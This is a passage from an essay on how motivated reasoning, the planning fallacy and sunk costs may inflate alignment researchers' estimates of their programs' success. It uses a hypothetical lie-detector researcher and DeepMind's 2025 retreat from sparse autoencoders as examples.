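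Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied that the asymmetry in how people learn from good and bad news survived three further tests. Burton and colleagues (2022) then ran three preregistered versions of the experiment, with 300 participants in all, using events that were neither good nor bad. They still found lopsided updating, which optimism can't explain, and the results varied with the sample and the method of analysis. The standard design is therefore a poor way to show that people learn unevenly from good and bad news, though they may still do so.

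Hutmacher and colleagues leave the dispute open. They cite several studies, including a 2025 replication by Anglin and colleagues, in which people did change their minds in response to evidence. They also describe a proposal that wishes may not affect updating directly, and that the bias enters earlier, when people choose and judge the evidence. Dana's third run would mislead her either way, since she could update perfectly on the evidence she accepted and still go wrong because of what she had thrown out. The tendency to rate agreeable evidence more highly is also better established than a direct effect on updating, because researchers have replicated it many times with different topics and methods.

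### Telling a wish from a belief

Before anyone can call Dana's confidence motivated, Hutmacher and colleagues would want to know what conditions made her prone to motivated reasoning, which mental process biased her judgment, and whether her wish or her prior beliefs caused the bias.

Dana's situation looks favorable to motivated reasoning. It seems to be strongest when a conclusion matters to someone's identity, and Dana has spent years becoming known as the lie-detector person. It is also more common when evidence is ambiguous. But she also strongly wants to be accurate, since she would rather not spend another five years on something that fails. Wishful beliefs are also harder to keep when they will soon be tested. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of an athlete, who gains nothing by believing in a talent that the next performance will disprove. Dana's claims about current models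 are tested this way every week, but her claims about superhuman models aren't, so we should expect more wishful thinking about whether the detector will carry over to superhuman models than about whether it works today.

To identify the process, someone would have to watch her work or look through her records. A log of every run would show whether she checks failures more thoroughly than successes. Her final estimate can't show that, because a person who simply knew less about the test could arrive at the same number.

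The cause is the hardest of the three to establish. Dana both wants and expects the detector to work, and either could explain why she distrusts a failure. If she has good grounds for thinking the method is sound, a failed test is more likely to contain a mistake than a successful one. Some philosophers and psychologists therefore regard some extra scrutiny of failures as rational. Others reply that the soundness of a test doesn't depend on whether anyone likes its result, and that the earlier beliefs may themselves have come from a biased search. Experiments can't settle which standard is right, but they can separate the effect of wanting a result from the effect of expecting it.

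Celniker and Ditto (2024) asked people whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. The participants then rated the methods of a made-up study, some without knowing its results. Both beliefs and wishes affected the ratings. Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, describe an experiment by Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec that separates wishes from beliefs in another way. Participants were paid to make accurate predictions, first with no stake in the outcome and then with one. Some reversed their predictions when the outcome they had thought less likely would pay them more. Their knowledge hadn't changed, so prior beliefs can't easily explain the reversal.

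There is also some evidence from professionals. Caplin and Leahy cite a 1990 study by Ito of Japanese companies' exchange rate forecasts. Exporters, who gain when the yen falls, tended to expect a lower yen than importers did. These companies were forecasting something that affected their profits, which is closer to Dana's situation than a student's guess about burglary. However, they were not forecasting the success of their own ideas, and they would soon find out if they were wrong.

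Similar tests would work for alignment. Researchers could rate an experiment's design before learning its result. A sponsor could also compare Dana with someone who gives the detector the same odds of success but has no stake in it. If both are equally suspicious of a failed test, their shared belief may be enough to explain the suspicion. If only Dana is suspicious, her stake is the more likely cause.

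Mistakes in published estimates are another clue. Random errors should raise an estimate about as often as they lower it, so if nearly all of a program's errors favor it, that pattern needs an explanation. Motivated reasoning could be the cause, but so could the optimizer's curse. Asking the same team to estimate again from fresh data might distinguish the two. If the first estimate was high only by luck, the second should usually be lower, whereas a team that wants a high figure may well produce another one.

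### Why a little optimism might pay

*Optimal Expectations*, by the economists Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), explains why optimism bias might persist. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so a hopeful belief makes them happier now, but it also leads to worse decisions. In the model, people hold the beliefs that maximize their average well-being over their lives, counting both the pleasure of anticipation and the harm from bad decisions. They don't consciously choose these beliefs, and they don't know the beliefs are biased.

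In the model, some optimism is usually best because a small overestimate adds more pleasure than it does harm. The pleasure rises roughly in proportion to the overestimate (a first-order gain), while the harm from worse decisions rises with its square (a second-order loss). The harm starts small because a slight change from the best possible decision makes almost no difference to the outcome.

Suppose overestimating by x percentage points gives Dana x units of pleasure and does her 0.05x² units of harm.

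| Overestimate | Pleasure | Cost of worse decisions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 points | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 points | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Her best overestimate is 10 points. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people may start out hopeful ("This paper will be easy to write") and think harder when a mistake would have serious consequences. They note that professional forecasters, such as meteorologists and oddsmakers, are very accurate.

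The calculation leaves out everyone else who uses Dana's estimate. Suppose nine funders and recruits rely on it, and each loses as much as she does from worse decisions but gets none of the pleasure of anticipation. Her 10-point overestimate still gives her 10 units of pleasure, but the ten of them now lose 50 units in total. The best overestimate for the group is one point. Dana has no reason to notice this, because her own loss is still 5 units.

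The losses are also small only for people who would otherwise have decided well. If choosing an agenda has already inflated Dana's odds by 15 points, as the optimizer's curse can easily do, then each user loses 1.55 units from one more point, about 31 times the loss from the first point. Similarly, if an AI company already moves too fast because others bear much of the risk, even a little extra optimism about alignment takes it further from the right speed and does first-order harm. These figures are only illustrations, and Brunnermeier and Parker did not write about research programs. Their argument justifies hopeful beliefs by the benefit to the person who holds them, so it can't simply be extended to everyone who acts on those beliefs.

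Caplin and Leahy find it odd that such a person weighs the costs of a belief using the true probabilities and then acts on the false ones. In their own model, a belief is costly to hold when the evidence makes it implausible. For an agenda that can only succeed or fail, this gives a simple rule:

believed odds of success = true odds × *e*^(*θd*)

Here *d* is how much better success would be than failure, and *θ* is larger when a distorted belief is easier to hold. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. If wishful thinking doubles the perceived odds, a 20% chance becomes 33%. A 1% chance becomes 2% and a 95% chance becomes 97%, so the shift in percentage points is largest when the outcome is uncertain.

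The two models make different predictions about how high stakes affect bias. Brunnermeier and Parker expect people to be more accurate when they have more to lose from a biased belief. Caplin and Leahy expect the most wishful thinking when success would be far better than failure and little evidence distinguishes the competing theories. Caplin and Leahy's conditions fit alignment rather well, but neither model is based on data on scientists, and we can't infer the size of the bias from a good fit.

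### Small biases in long arguments

Wishful thinking can be hard to spot because it may consist of many small choices. A consultant analyzed the cost-effectiveness of a medical device for the startup developing it, then reread the work about ten years later. The company had paid well and never asked for a favorable result. Yet the consultant had slightly favored the device in almost every choice, so the paper's middle estimate was closer to the best case. Peer reviewers had missed this because each choice was reasonable. This is only one person's recollection, but small biases in the same direction add up in any estimate that depends on many choices.

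Suppose that five things must go right for Dana's detector to work on superhuman models, and that a fair estimate gives each a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it have gone right. The chance that all five go right is then 17%. If she is slightly optimistic and gives each an 80% chance, her overall estimate rises to 33%. An outsider could question any one of her figures without being able to show that it is biased, since 80% is a reasonable guess.

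Bias can also build up as a researcher works through a single question. If her choices of what to ask, what to read, how to judge it and what to remember each shift the odds by 12% in the same direction, an even chance becomes 61%. If colleagues who share her hopes add the same combined shift again, it becomes 71%. The 12% is roughly the size of the effect in experiments where people rate evidence, but rating evidence slightly more kindly doesn't necessarily shift the odds by 12%. The calculation also assumes that nothing corrects the bias. An expert who already knows all the main arguments might lose little by reading selectively.

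Expertise may not protect researchers much against motivated reasoning. Hutmacher and colleagues report conflicting results on whether scientific reasoning ability reduces it or helps people defend what they already think. Rewards for accuracy and feedback about one's biases do reduce it somewhat. Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that expert intuition is reliable only in fairly regular environments where people get plenty of practice and quick, clear feedback. Chess meets all of these conditions. Alignment researchers get feedback on their experiments, but nobody has yet seen whether an agenda works on superhuman systems.

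These biases can affect pessimists as well as optimists. A researcher known for arguing that alignment is extremely hard also has something to lose, and might examine a reassuring result as suspiciously as Dana examines a failure. Small choices can also add up to a pessimistic conclusion. Carlsmith, in a 2022 report on power-seeking AI, listed six conditions that would all have to hold for a catastrophe and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), listed conditions that would all have to hold for things to go well, and put the chance of disaster above 90%. Both may have reasoned in good faith. But lowering each probability by a few percentage points would make Carlsmith's future look safer and Soares's look more dangerous, though no single estimate would look wrong.

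## The planning fallacy in research programs

A detailed plan can make a program look too promising even to researchers who would be content with any answer. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate a project's time, cost or difficulty even though similar past projects overran. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) describes scientists and writers as "notoriously prone" to it, even after missing many of their own schedules. Wishful thinking sometimes contributes, but people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

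### The inside view and the outside view

A forecast can take the inside view, which builds from the details of the case, or the outside view, which starts from the record of similar cases. For the sales of a new novel, the details include its author, style and plot, and the record is how novels generally sell. Kahneman and Tversky thought people rely mainly on the details, even when these are scanty and the record is available.

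The inside view usually underestimates how long a plan will take. A building opens on schedule only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Suppose a project faces twenty possible mishaps, each with an independent 3% chance of happening. Each one is unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens is 46%. Managers who know this may add a margin, but it tends to be too small because they start from the original date and adjust from there. Someone taking the outside view asks only how long such projects usually take, so they don't have to guess what will go wrong.

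In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes how he discovered the difference between the inside and outside views. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. It included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

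Kahneman then asked Fox about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. He couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten from a comparable stage. He ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox's own written estimate had been about as hopeful as everyone else's, because he had never connected what he knew about other teams with the forecast for this one.

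After a few minutes of discussion, the team carried on as before. The book took eight more years to finish. By then Kahneman had left Israel and the ministry's enthusiasm had faded, and nobody used the book.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke and doesn't count it as evidence for the outside view. The figures also came from one man's memory. The story is more useful for explaining how the inside view failed. The team had extrapolated from its first chapters, which were easier than the rest, and from a period when it was probably most committed. It couldn't have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and trouble with officials that came later. Kahneman had asked only when they would finish, so nobody's estimate allowed for the chance that they never would. A research group that says it needs five years may also be leaving out the chance that it will never finish.

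### What people think about when they predict

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five studies of university students. In the first, 37 students close to finishing an honors thesis predicted when they would submit it. The 33 who had submitted by the time the records ended had expected to take 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. Only 30% of all 37 students met their prediction. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

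The second study covered household tasks as well as coursework. Students finished about 40% of these tasks by the predicted time, although they had been 70–74% sure they would. Students who knew the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the others, which makes it less likely that they were only trying to make a good impression.

Students in the third study spoke their thoughts aloud while they predicted when they would finish. On average, 71% of these thoughts were about the work going to plan, 3% were about what might get in the way, and 7% were about past experience, mostly projects that had gone well. When asked about a time they had finished late, most students could remember one. But they gave more temporary and occasion-specific causes for their own lateness than for a friend's. A student who blames a late essay on a broken laptop has no reason to allow extra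 time for the next one.

If people overlook the past, reminding them of it might help. Buehler and colleagues tried this with 123 students who had one or two weeks to complete a computer exercise that took about an hour. One group predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. A third group did the same, then described what could lead them to finish this exercise at their usual time.

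| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Connected the past with this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

Recalling the past did little by itself. When students connected it with the exercise, the optimism disappeared and their predictions were right on average. Individual predictions were no more accurate, because students now overestimated about as much as they underestimated. The predictions also did not distinguish early finishers from late ones any better.

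In the last study, outsiders overestimated how long the exercise would take. Other students predicted when people in the first group would finish. These observers paid more attention to possible obstacles and past performance, and they expected the exercise to take 8.5 days. The people doing it predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. Someone who relied entirely on the students' memories of similar work would have been far too pessimistic, because the students did this exercise earlier than they remembered doing such work.

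Later research supports the planning fallacy better than it supports the remedies. *Backward planning*, which tests another way to make predictions more realistic, cites several studies that found the same underestimation in personal, academic and work-related tasks. Sanna and Schwarz reported in 2004 that students overcame both overconfidence and the planning fallacy by listing reasons they might do badly in an exam. But Munnich, Ortega and colleagues could not replicate this result, as they reported in a 2018 conference poster, *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*.

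The students Buehler and colleagues studied were planning days or weeks ahead. A research program that lasts for years leaves much more time for problems to arise, so its overrun could well be worse, but the student data don't show by how much. Thesis students who predicted longer times generally did take longer (the correlation was 0.77), so a funder comparing programs may still be able to use their schedules to rank them roughly by duration, even if every schedule is too optimistic.

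### When a late finish means failure

An overrun reduces a program's chance of success only if the program has a deadline. Suppose Dana expects her lie detector to take another two to five years, with all times in that range equally likely, and expects superhuman models to arrive in four. She has a 67% chance of being ready. If the work takes 1.6 times as long as she expects, as the theses did, the range becomes 3.2 to 8 years and her chance falls to 17%. If superhuman models were ten years away, she would be ready in either case.

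Misjudging how long work will take therefore does the most harm when the planned finish is close to the deadline, so a goal like OpenAI's four years for superalignment is very sensitive to such errors. The student studies suggest that people can sometimes fall behind schedule and still meet a deadline. In Buehler and colleagues' second study, only 39% of students with an external deadline finished by the date they had predicted, but 81% met the deadline. They had planned to finish early, which left room for delays. Dana's plan may have less slack, and she can't ask for an extension, because her deadline depends on how fast other people build superhuman models.

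A researcher could also deliver less than planned. The planners of the Sydney Opera House expected it to open in 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 for $102 million. A research team under pressure might likewise produce a detector that works only on current models and call the program a success. Anyone checking the team's forecast should therefore first check whether the goal has changed.

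Small errors in estimating each step's chance of success also compound over a plan, as in Dana's earlier estimate for superhuman models. A plan with five independent steps has a 59% chance of success if each step has a 90% chance, but only 33% if each has an 80% chance.

People often don't do this multiplication. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is 48%. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from one number, here the 90%, and don't adjust far enough from it. Dana could estimate every step of her program correctly and still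 be too optimistic about the whole if she judged it by feel.

### When multiplying makes the odds too low

Bar-Hillel also offered a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was only 10% red. Most people preferred an even bet, although the chance of at least one red is 52%. They underestimated how much small chances add up. Researchers with several ways around each obstacle could likewise underestimate their own program's chance of success.

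The table shows how much this can matter for a program with five steps, if every method has an 80% chance of working.

| Structure of the program | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One method for each step, all independent | 33% |
| Two methods for each step, all independent | 82% |
| Two methods for each step, but the second always fails when the first does | 33% |
| One method for each step, and the steps all succeed or fail together | 80% |

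With two independent methods, a step fails only 4% of the time, and the chance that all five steps succeed is 82%. The last row could apply if all of Dana's steps depended on a single fact, such as whether AI models represent lies in a consistent way. If the first step worked, she would know that they do, and the rest would follow. The overall chance of success is the product of each step's chance given that the earlier ones succeeded, which can be much higher than its chance on its own.

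The result also depends on who writes the list. A critic could split each of five steps in two, give all ten a 90% chance, and lower the estimated chance of success from 59% to 35% without having learned anything about the program. To leave the estimate unchanged, each half-step would need a chance of about 95%. People who give 90% to any step that seems "probably fine" can make almost any project look hopeless by splitting it into enough steps.

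Researchers do change course when a method fails, which a fixed list of steps leaves out. But some steps have no substitute. If every version of the detector needs access to a model's internals and the company that owns the model refuses, having two methods of reading them doesn't help Dana. Before accepting 33% or 82%, a funder would want to know which steps have no substitute and whether the backups could all fail for the same reason.

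### Researchers who expect other people to be optimistic

White and Hind (2015), in *Projection of participant recruitment to primary care research*, interviewed ten investigators and study managers about British medical studies that recruited patients mainly through family doctors. All of them thought investigators were generally too optimistic about recruitment. Several said they tried to be as pessimistic as possible about their own studies. Some interviewees also said they had met their initial targets, which later turned out not to be strictly true.

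One of the self-described pessimists explained that recruitment usually starts slowly, builds up, peaks and then tails off, and was surprised that planners always draw it as a straight line. The interviewer asked what the line had looked like for this investigator's own study, and it had been straight too. Like Fox, the investigator knew the general pattern but hadn't applied it to their own work.

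The interviews can't establish whether the cautious interviewees were wrong about themselves. Five of the nine studies had missed their planned recruitment schedule, but even a cautious forecast can prove too high. The sample was also small, and the interviewer already knew four of the interviewees. Studies that compare trial forecasts with results measure investigators' optimism more reliably.

The interviews are better evidence of how the estimates go wrong. One investigator described a doctor with an interest in back pain who sees two or three such patients a week and multiplies by the five doctors in the practice. But patients with back pain come to this doctor because of that interest, and the other doctors may each see only one a week. The doctor could make that mistake without any wishful thinking. Other errors begin with the funding application. Two investigators spoke of pressure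 to fit a study into a timescale that funders would accept, and a study manager said that teams normally start with their target number and timescale and "work backward". The team may then privately expect to take longer than it tells the funder.

### Choosing the comparison class

Using past projects still requires judgment, because someone has to decide which projects count. The investigator who drew the straight line had also found that recruitment rates in two earlier studies of a similar population could differ three- or fourfold. White and Hind note the temptation to use the more optimistic figure.

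Alignment researchers have far more choice about which past projects to compare theirs with, because nobody has yet aligned a superhuman system and so there is no record of similar attempts. Dana might compare her program with software tools that already had a working prototype, while a critic might compare it with attempts to solve scientific problems that nobody understood. If 50% of the first group and 2% of the second had succeeded, both could claim to have taken the outside view and still keep the opinion they started with.

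Kahneman and Tversky conceded part of this. They called some forecasting problems "essentially unique", such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukemia, and said that experts would have to rely on the details in such cases. They also noted that a broad class provides plenty of cases but these may have little in common with the project, while a narrower, more similar class may be too small to show the full range of outcomes. *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever seems special about the current one, but limits this advice to projects broadly similar to earlier ones.

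One reply is to forecast something that different projects have in common. A new battery and a new vaccine are hard to compare by cost, but Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing such projects by the percentage they go over budget, which depends largely on how realistic the planners were. Dana can't look up a success rate for aligning superhuman systems, but she can look up how late her last ten experiments were and how often similar teams delivered what they had announced.

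Kahneman and Tversky also observed that a problem seems more unusual to people who know it in detail or are deeply involved in it. Dana's feeling that her program has no close comparison is therefore weak evidence that it has none. Somebody outside the program could choose several plausible classes before looking up their success rates, which would make it harder for either side to pick the class that suits its view. Rates of 5%, 15% and 30% would not give a precise forecast, but if Dana claimed 80%, she would need to explain why her program should do so much better. Kahneman and Tversky thought that the record gives some protection against completely unrealistic predictions but does not guarantee accurate ones.

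Kahneman and Tversky still wanted experts to use what they know about the case. They suggested moving the expert's intuitive estimate toward the average for similar cases, and moving it less the more often the expert could tell which of two cases will do better. Suppose a publisher's instinct is that a book will sell 12,000 copies, when similar books average 4,000, and he thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting one gives 0.6, so he keeps 60% of the gap between his estimate and the average, and forecasts 8,800 copies. They presented this method as a suggestion that nobody had systematically tested.

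An expert might object that this method will almost never predict an exceptional success, which is what researchers with ambitious agendas hope for. Kahneman and Tversky agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional. A funder might accept those errors if one success would make up for many failures. It would then be backing the program for what it might achieve, and wouldn't need to believe that the program will probably work.

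Dana could find both an average and some indication of how well people predict such things for her schedule and her results on current models. She has neither for the alignment of superhuman systems, so she can't get an estimate from the outside view. It does give her a reason to distrust any confident estimate, including her own 80% and her critic's 2%.

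## Sunk costs and the decision to continue

A research group has to reassess its chances of success whenever an experiment fails or a grant comes up for renewal, and by then it may have put years into the program. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can get back. It shouldn't affect the decision to continue because it is the same either way.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, give the example of two friends with tickets to a football game when a blizzard begins. One won his ticket in a radio contest and would rather stay home. The other paid $12 and wants to go so that the money isn't wasted. But he has lost the $12 either way, and if he goes, he also has to sit in the snow.

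### What past work is still worth

Past work is a good reason to continue if it makes the remaining work easier or more likely to succeed. After five years on the lie detector, Dana has skills, software, a large set of test data and a list of methods that don't work. A newcomer would have to build or learn all of this.

Suppose a working detector would be worth $10 million to Dana's funder, and Dana needs another $1 million to finish hers, which has a 20% chance of success. A rival agenda has a 40% chance of producing something equally valuable, but she would be starting from nothing and would need $3.5 million. Continuing is worth $1 million on average (20% of $10 million, minus the $1 million cost), and switching is worth $0.5 million. Dana should continue, even though the rival is twice as likely to succeed. A newcomer who would need $3.5 million for either agenda should choose the rival.

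This calculation does not include what Dana has already spent. If a failed test cut the detector's chance of working to 10%, continuing would be worth nothing on average, and she should switch. Her dead ends do affect the decision, since they save her from repeating mistakes but also leave fewer ways for the detector to work. To check whether sunk costs are influencing her, she could ask whether someone who inherited her skills, tools and data would take on the program.

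### Spending more after a loss

Arkes and Blumer tested the sunk cost effect with real money at a university theater. They randomly charged the first 60 buyers of season tickets $15, $13 or $8, then counted the tickets they used. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with about 3.3 in each discount group. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly. This evidence is fairly weak, because price had no significant effect over the whole season and the first-half differences were significant only on one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in the predicted direction.

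Hypothetical decisions produced much larger effects. Students imagined that they were the president of an airline company with a $10 million project to build a plane that radar couldn't detect. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a plane that radar couldn't detect either, and that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would have spent the last 10% of the budget. Another group imagined that the company hadn't started and could spend $1 million on building such a plane. Only 10 of 60 students (17%) would have gone ahead. Raising the price of the new plane to $10 million gave the same result, 10 out of 60.

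A better comparison would offer the nearly finished plane to someone who hadn't paid for it. Only students in the first group could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, report that some researchers think studies have often confused the effect of sunk costs with the appeal of completing a project.

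Escalation of commitment means persisting with a failing course of action, often by putting more money or effort into it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) studied whether people do this more when they made the original decision themselves. In the study, 240 business students each played an executive at a company with falling income. Some chose which of two product lines would get extra development money, and others were told that someone else had chosen. They then saw how both lines had performed and divided a further sum between them. Students gave far more to a failing line if they had chosen it themselves.

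Students who had made the original choice may have been trying to justify it, but they may also have had more faith in it from the start. Like Van den Steen's agents, they had picked what looked best to them, so they had more reason than students who inherited someone else's choice to blame a bad result on luck. Either explanation could account for how they divided the money.

Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) found no escalation among 365 Polish speakers, a sample about 50% larger than Staw's. Participants gave more to the more promising product line. But Białek and colleagues left out a step in which Staw's students briefly justified their first choice. If people escalate to defend a decision, omitting this step could have weakened the effect. *A Replication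 and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw.

Roth and colleagues combined 98 estimates of the sunk cost effect from research between 1976 and 2013, and found clear evidence for it overall. Familiarity with economic decisions did not reliably reduce it. Some studies they describe did not find the effect. Households in Zambia used about the same amount of a water purification product regardless of what they had paid for it. In a computer treasure hunt, most players ignored what they had spent to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging there. That decision is quite similar to deciding whether to continue a line of research, although the players had only a game at stake. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, another meta-analysis, by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), examined sunk costs as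 one of many possible causes of escalation of commitment.

### Continuing at low odds and raising the odds

Dana might continue after a failed test while admitting that the detector has only a 10% chance of working. Her funder would be making a poor bet but would know the odds. Or she might convince herself that the chance was still 40%, and her stated odds would then mislead everyone who relied on them. Most of the experiments above measured only what people did with their money or tickets.

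| Experiment | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arkes and Blumer, theater | Tickets used | More use at full price, in the first half of the season only |
| Arkes and Blumer, plane | Willingness to spend | 85% with a sunk cost, 17% without |
| Arkes and Blumer, plane, new participants | Estimated chance of financial success | 41% with a sunk cost, 34% without |
| Staw | Division of money | More for a failing line if the student had chosen it |
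| Białek and colleagues | Division of money | No escalation |

The one experiment here that measured beliefs found a difference of 7 percentage points. Part of that difference may be justified, because a plane 90% complete has fewer technical problems left to solve than one nobody has started.

The 7-point difference in estimates also looks too small to explain the extra spending. The test result reported by Arkes and Blumer implies that individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Suppose students invest whenever their estimate exceeds a fixed level, and 17% exceed it without a sunk cost. If every estimate rose by 7 points, about 26% would exceed that level, but 85% of the students with a sunk cost invested. This calculation is rough because it combines answers from different students and assumes that estimates were normally distributed, but it suggests that most of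 the extra spending did not depend on inflated beliefs.

We therefore can't infer that a group has inflated its odds just because it keeps going. But the students did not have to defend their decision to anyone. A group applying for more money usually does, and it may find it hard to say that it wants to continue with a 10% chance of success.

Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether higher estimates of success made people invest or people raised their estimates because they had decided to invest. Optimism may well come first. Sleesman, writing for the University of Delaware, says positivity was a consistent factor in escalation across the settings he and his colleagues reviewed, which ranged from failing businesses to climbers facing bad weather on Mount Everest. An experimenter could test whether commitment raises estimates by asking people to estimate a project's odds of success just before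 they commit to it and again just after, before any new results arrive. If the estimates rose, commitment would be the likely cause.

### Letting someone else decide

If people escalate to defend their own decisions, someone who didn't start a project should find it easier to end. Arkes and Blumer asked some students to imagine they were president of Acme, a company building a plane, and gave other students the same story to judge as outsiders. Of those who imagined being president, 85% would have finished the plane, as would a smaller majority of the outsiders, 64%.

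Some evidence comes from real organizations. In *Banking on Commitment*, a study of commercial lending, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that changing the decision maker reduced escalation, as did closer monitoring. Dunegan and colleagues (1989) studied another organization and found conditional support for separating the decision to start from the decision to continue. However, a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt examined whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and FORRT, an open-science group that records replications, lists its outcome as mixed.

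McNamara and colleagues also found that some bankers resisted downgrading risky borrowers when a downgrade could lead the bank to intervene, and then committed more to those borrowers. A risk rating is similar to a stated probability of success, and these bankers had a reason to keep their ratings favorable whatever they privately believed. Likewise, if a funder reviews every program whose stated odds fall below 20%, many researchers may report 25% to avoid a review.

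Escalation could be more or less severe in research than in lending. Banks learn fairly soon whether a borrower is paying, while a research leader may wait years for a clear result. A new leader also lacks some of the knowledge that made the program seem worth continuing and may get little credit for finishing a predecessor's work, so she could be too quick to stop it. The best-known case from research and development is the supersonic airliner Concorde. Roth and colleagues recount that its costs exceeded expectations early on and that it got more money on the grounds that the earlier spending should not be wasted. But this single case doesn't show how often this happens or whether new managers would have canceled the project.

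### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, in which it had invested heavily. These are networks that break down a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each component would correspond to a concept people could recognize.

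Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team tested whether autoencoders helped to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways the detector had not seen in training. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity, detected them almost perfectly. Classifiers that used about 20 of the autoencoder's components worked on familiar types of request but did distinctly worse on new ones. The team thought unsuitable training data might be the cause, so it trained the autoencoders further on chat conversations, but this closed only about half the gap.

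Like Dana, these researchers looked for faults in a disappointing test, but they reported the failure that remained. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had a similar experience. Their paper *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, co-written with Neel Nanda, the DeepMind team's leader, found that simpler methods could match several apparent successes of autoencoders. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes promising results that repeatedly disappeared when the researchers compared them with a strong alternative, and admits that "we really wanted SAEs to win!"

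Smith and colleagues said that the team would give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but keep them as a tool, for instance for debugging. In an exchange with Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, Nanda said that the harmful-request test was only one reason for the change. Several other practical tests had failed, and the method had a long list of technical problems. Marks thought the harmful-request test was a poor one, because even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the probe. He also thought some of the evidence should lower people's hopes for interpretability in general.

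Later that year, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would instead work on specific safety problems and measure progress on tasks with objective results. The post says the team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, made "significant tactical errors" and could have progressed much faster with such tasks. It had been measuring how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity for a given number of active components. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from 2026, shows how misleading this measure can be. In an artificial test where the researchers knew the true components, three out of four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in activity but recovered only 7–9% of the components.

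The DeepMind researchers lowered both their expectations and their investment. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports him as saying that the most ambitious vision he once had for the field is "probably dead". A large past investment therefore doesn't always stop a group from changing direction. But this case doesn't show whether sunk costs delayed the change, because a poor measure of progress could have hidden the problem even from people with nothing invested.

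We also can't calculate how overoptimistic the team had been, because it gave no probability for its prediction. It had predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder components would work better on new kinds of request, and this seems to have been wrong.

Changing course may have been easier for this team than for many others. It could move to new problems at the same company, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the team's skills and tools remain useful for those problems. A small organization that dropped its only program might have to close. The team was also unusual in explaining its decision publicly. One commenter on the post remarked that "most people pivot quietly", and groups that never change course don't write such posts at all.

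The team may have given up too much. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that autoencoders are especially powerful for discovering unknown concepts, even if less effective for acting on known ones. That fits the team's view of what autoencoders are still good for. Another commenter worried that much of the field had stopped trying to understand intelligence at a fundamental level. The team concedes in the post that undirected basic science might produce the most important insights, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do.

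The post nevertheless concludes that many researchers persist too long with unproductive work, and the team now aims to get a good signal within two weeks on whether a direction is working. This conclusion rests on the researchers' experience, which may be lopsided because a group can eventually see the years it wasted by continuing too long but may never learn what it missed by stopping too early.

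## Team morale and the uses of confidence

Teams that give up too early lose good ideas, so leaders have a reason to keep morale high. But optimism spreads within a team, and its members can end up with a higher estimate of their agenda's chances than any of them would have reached alone.

### Counting the same evidence twice

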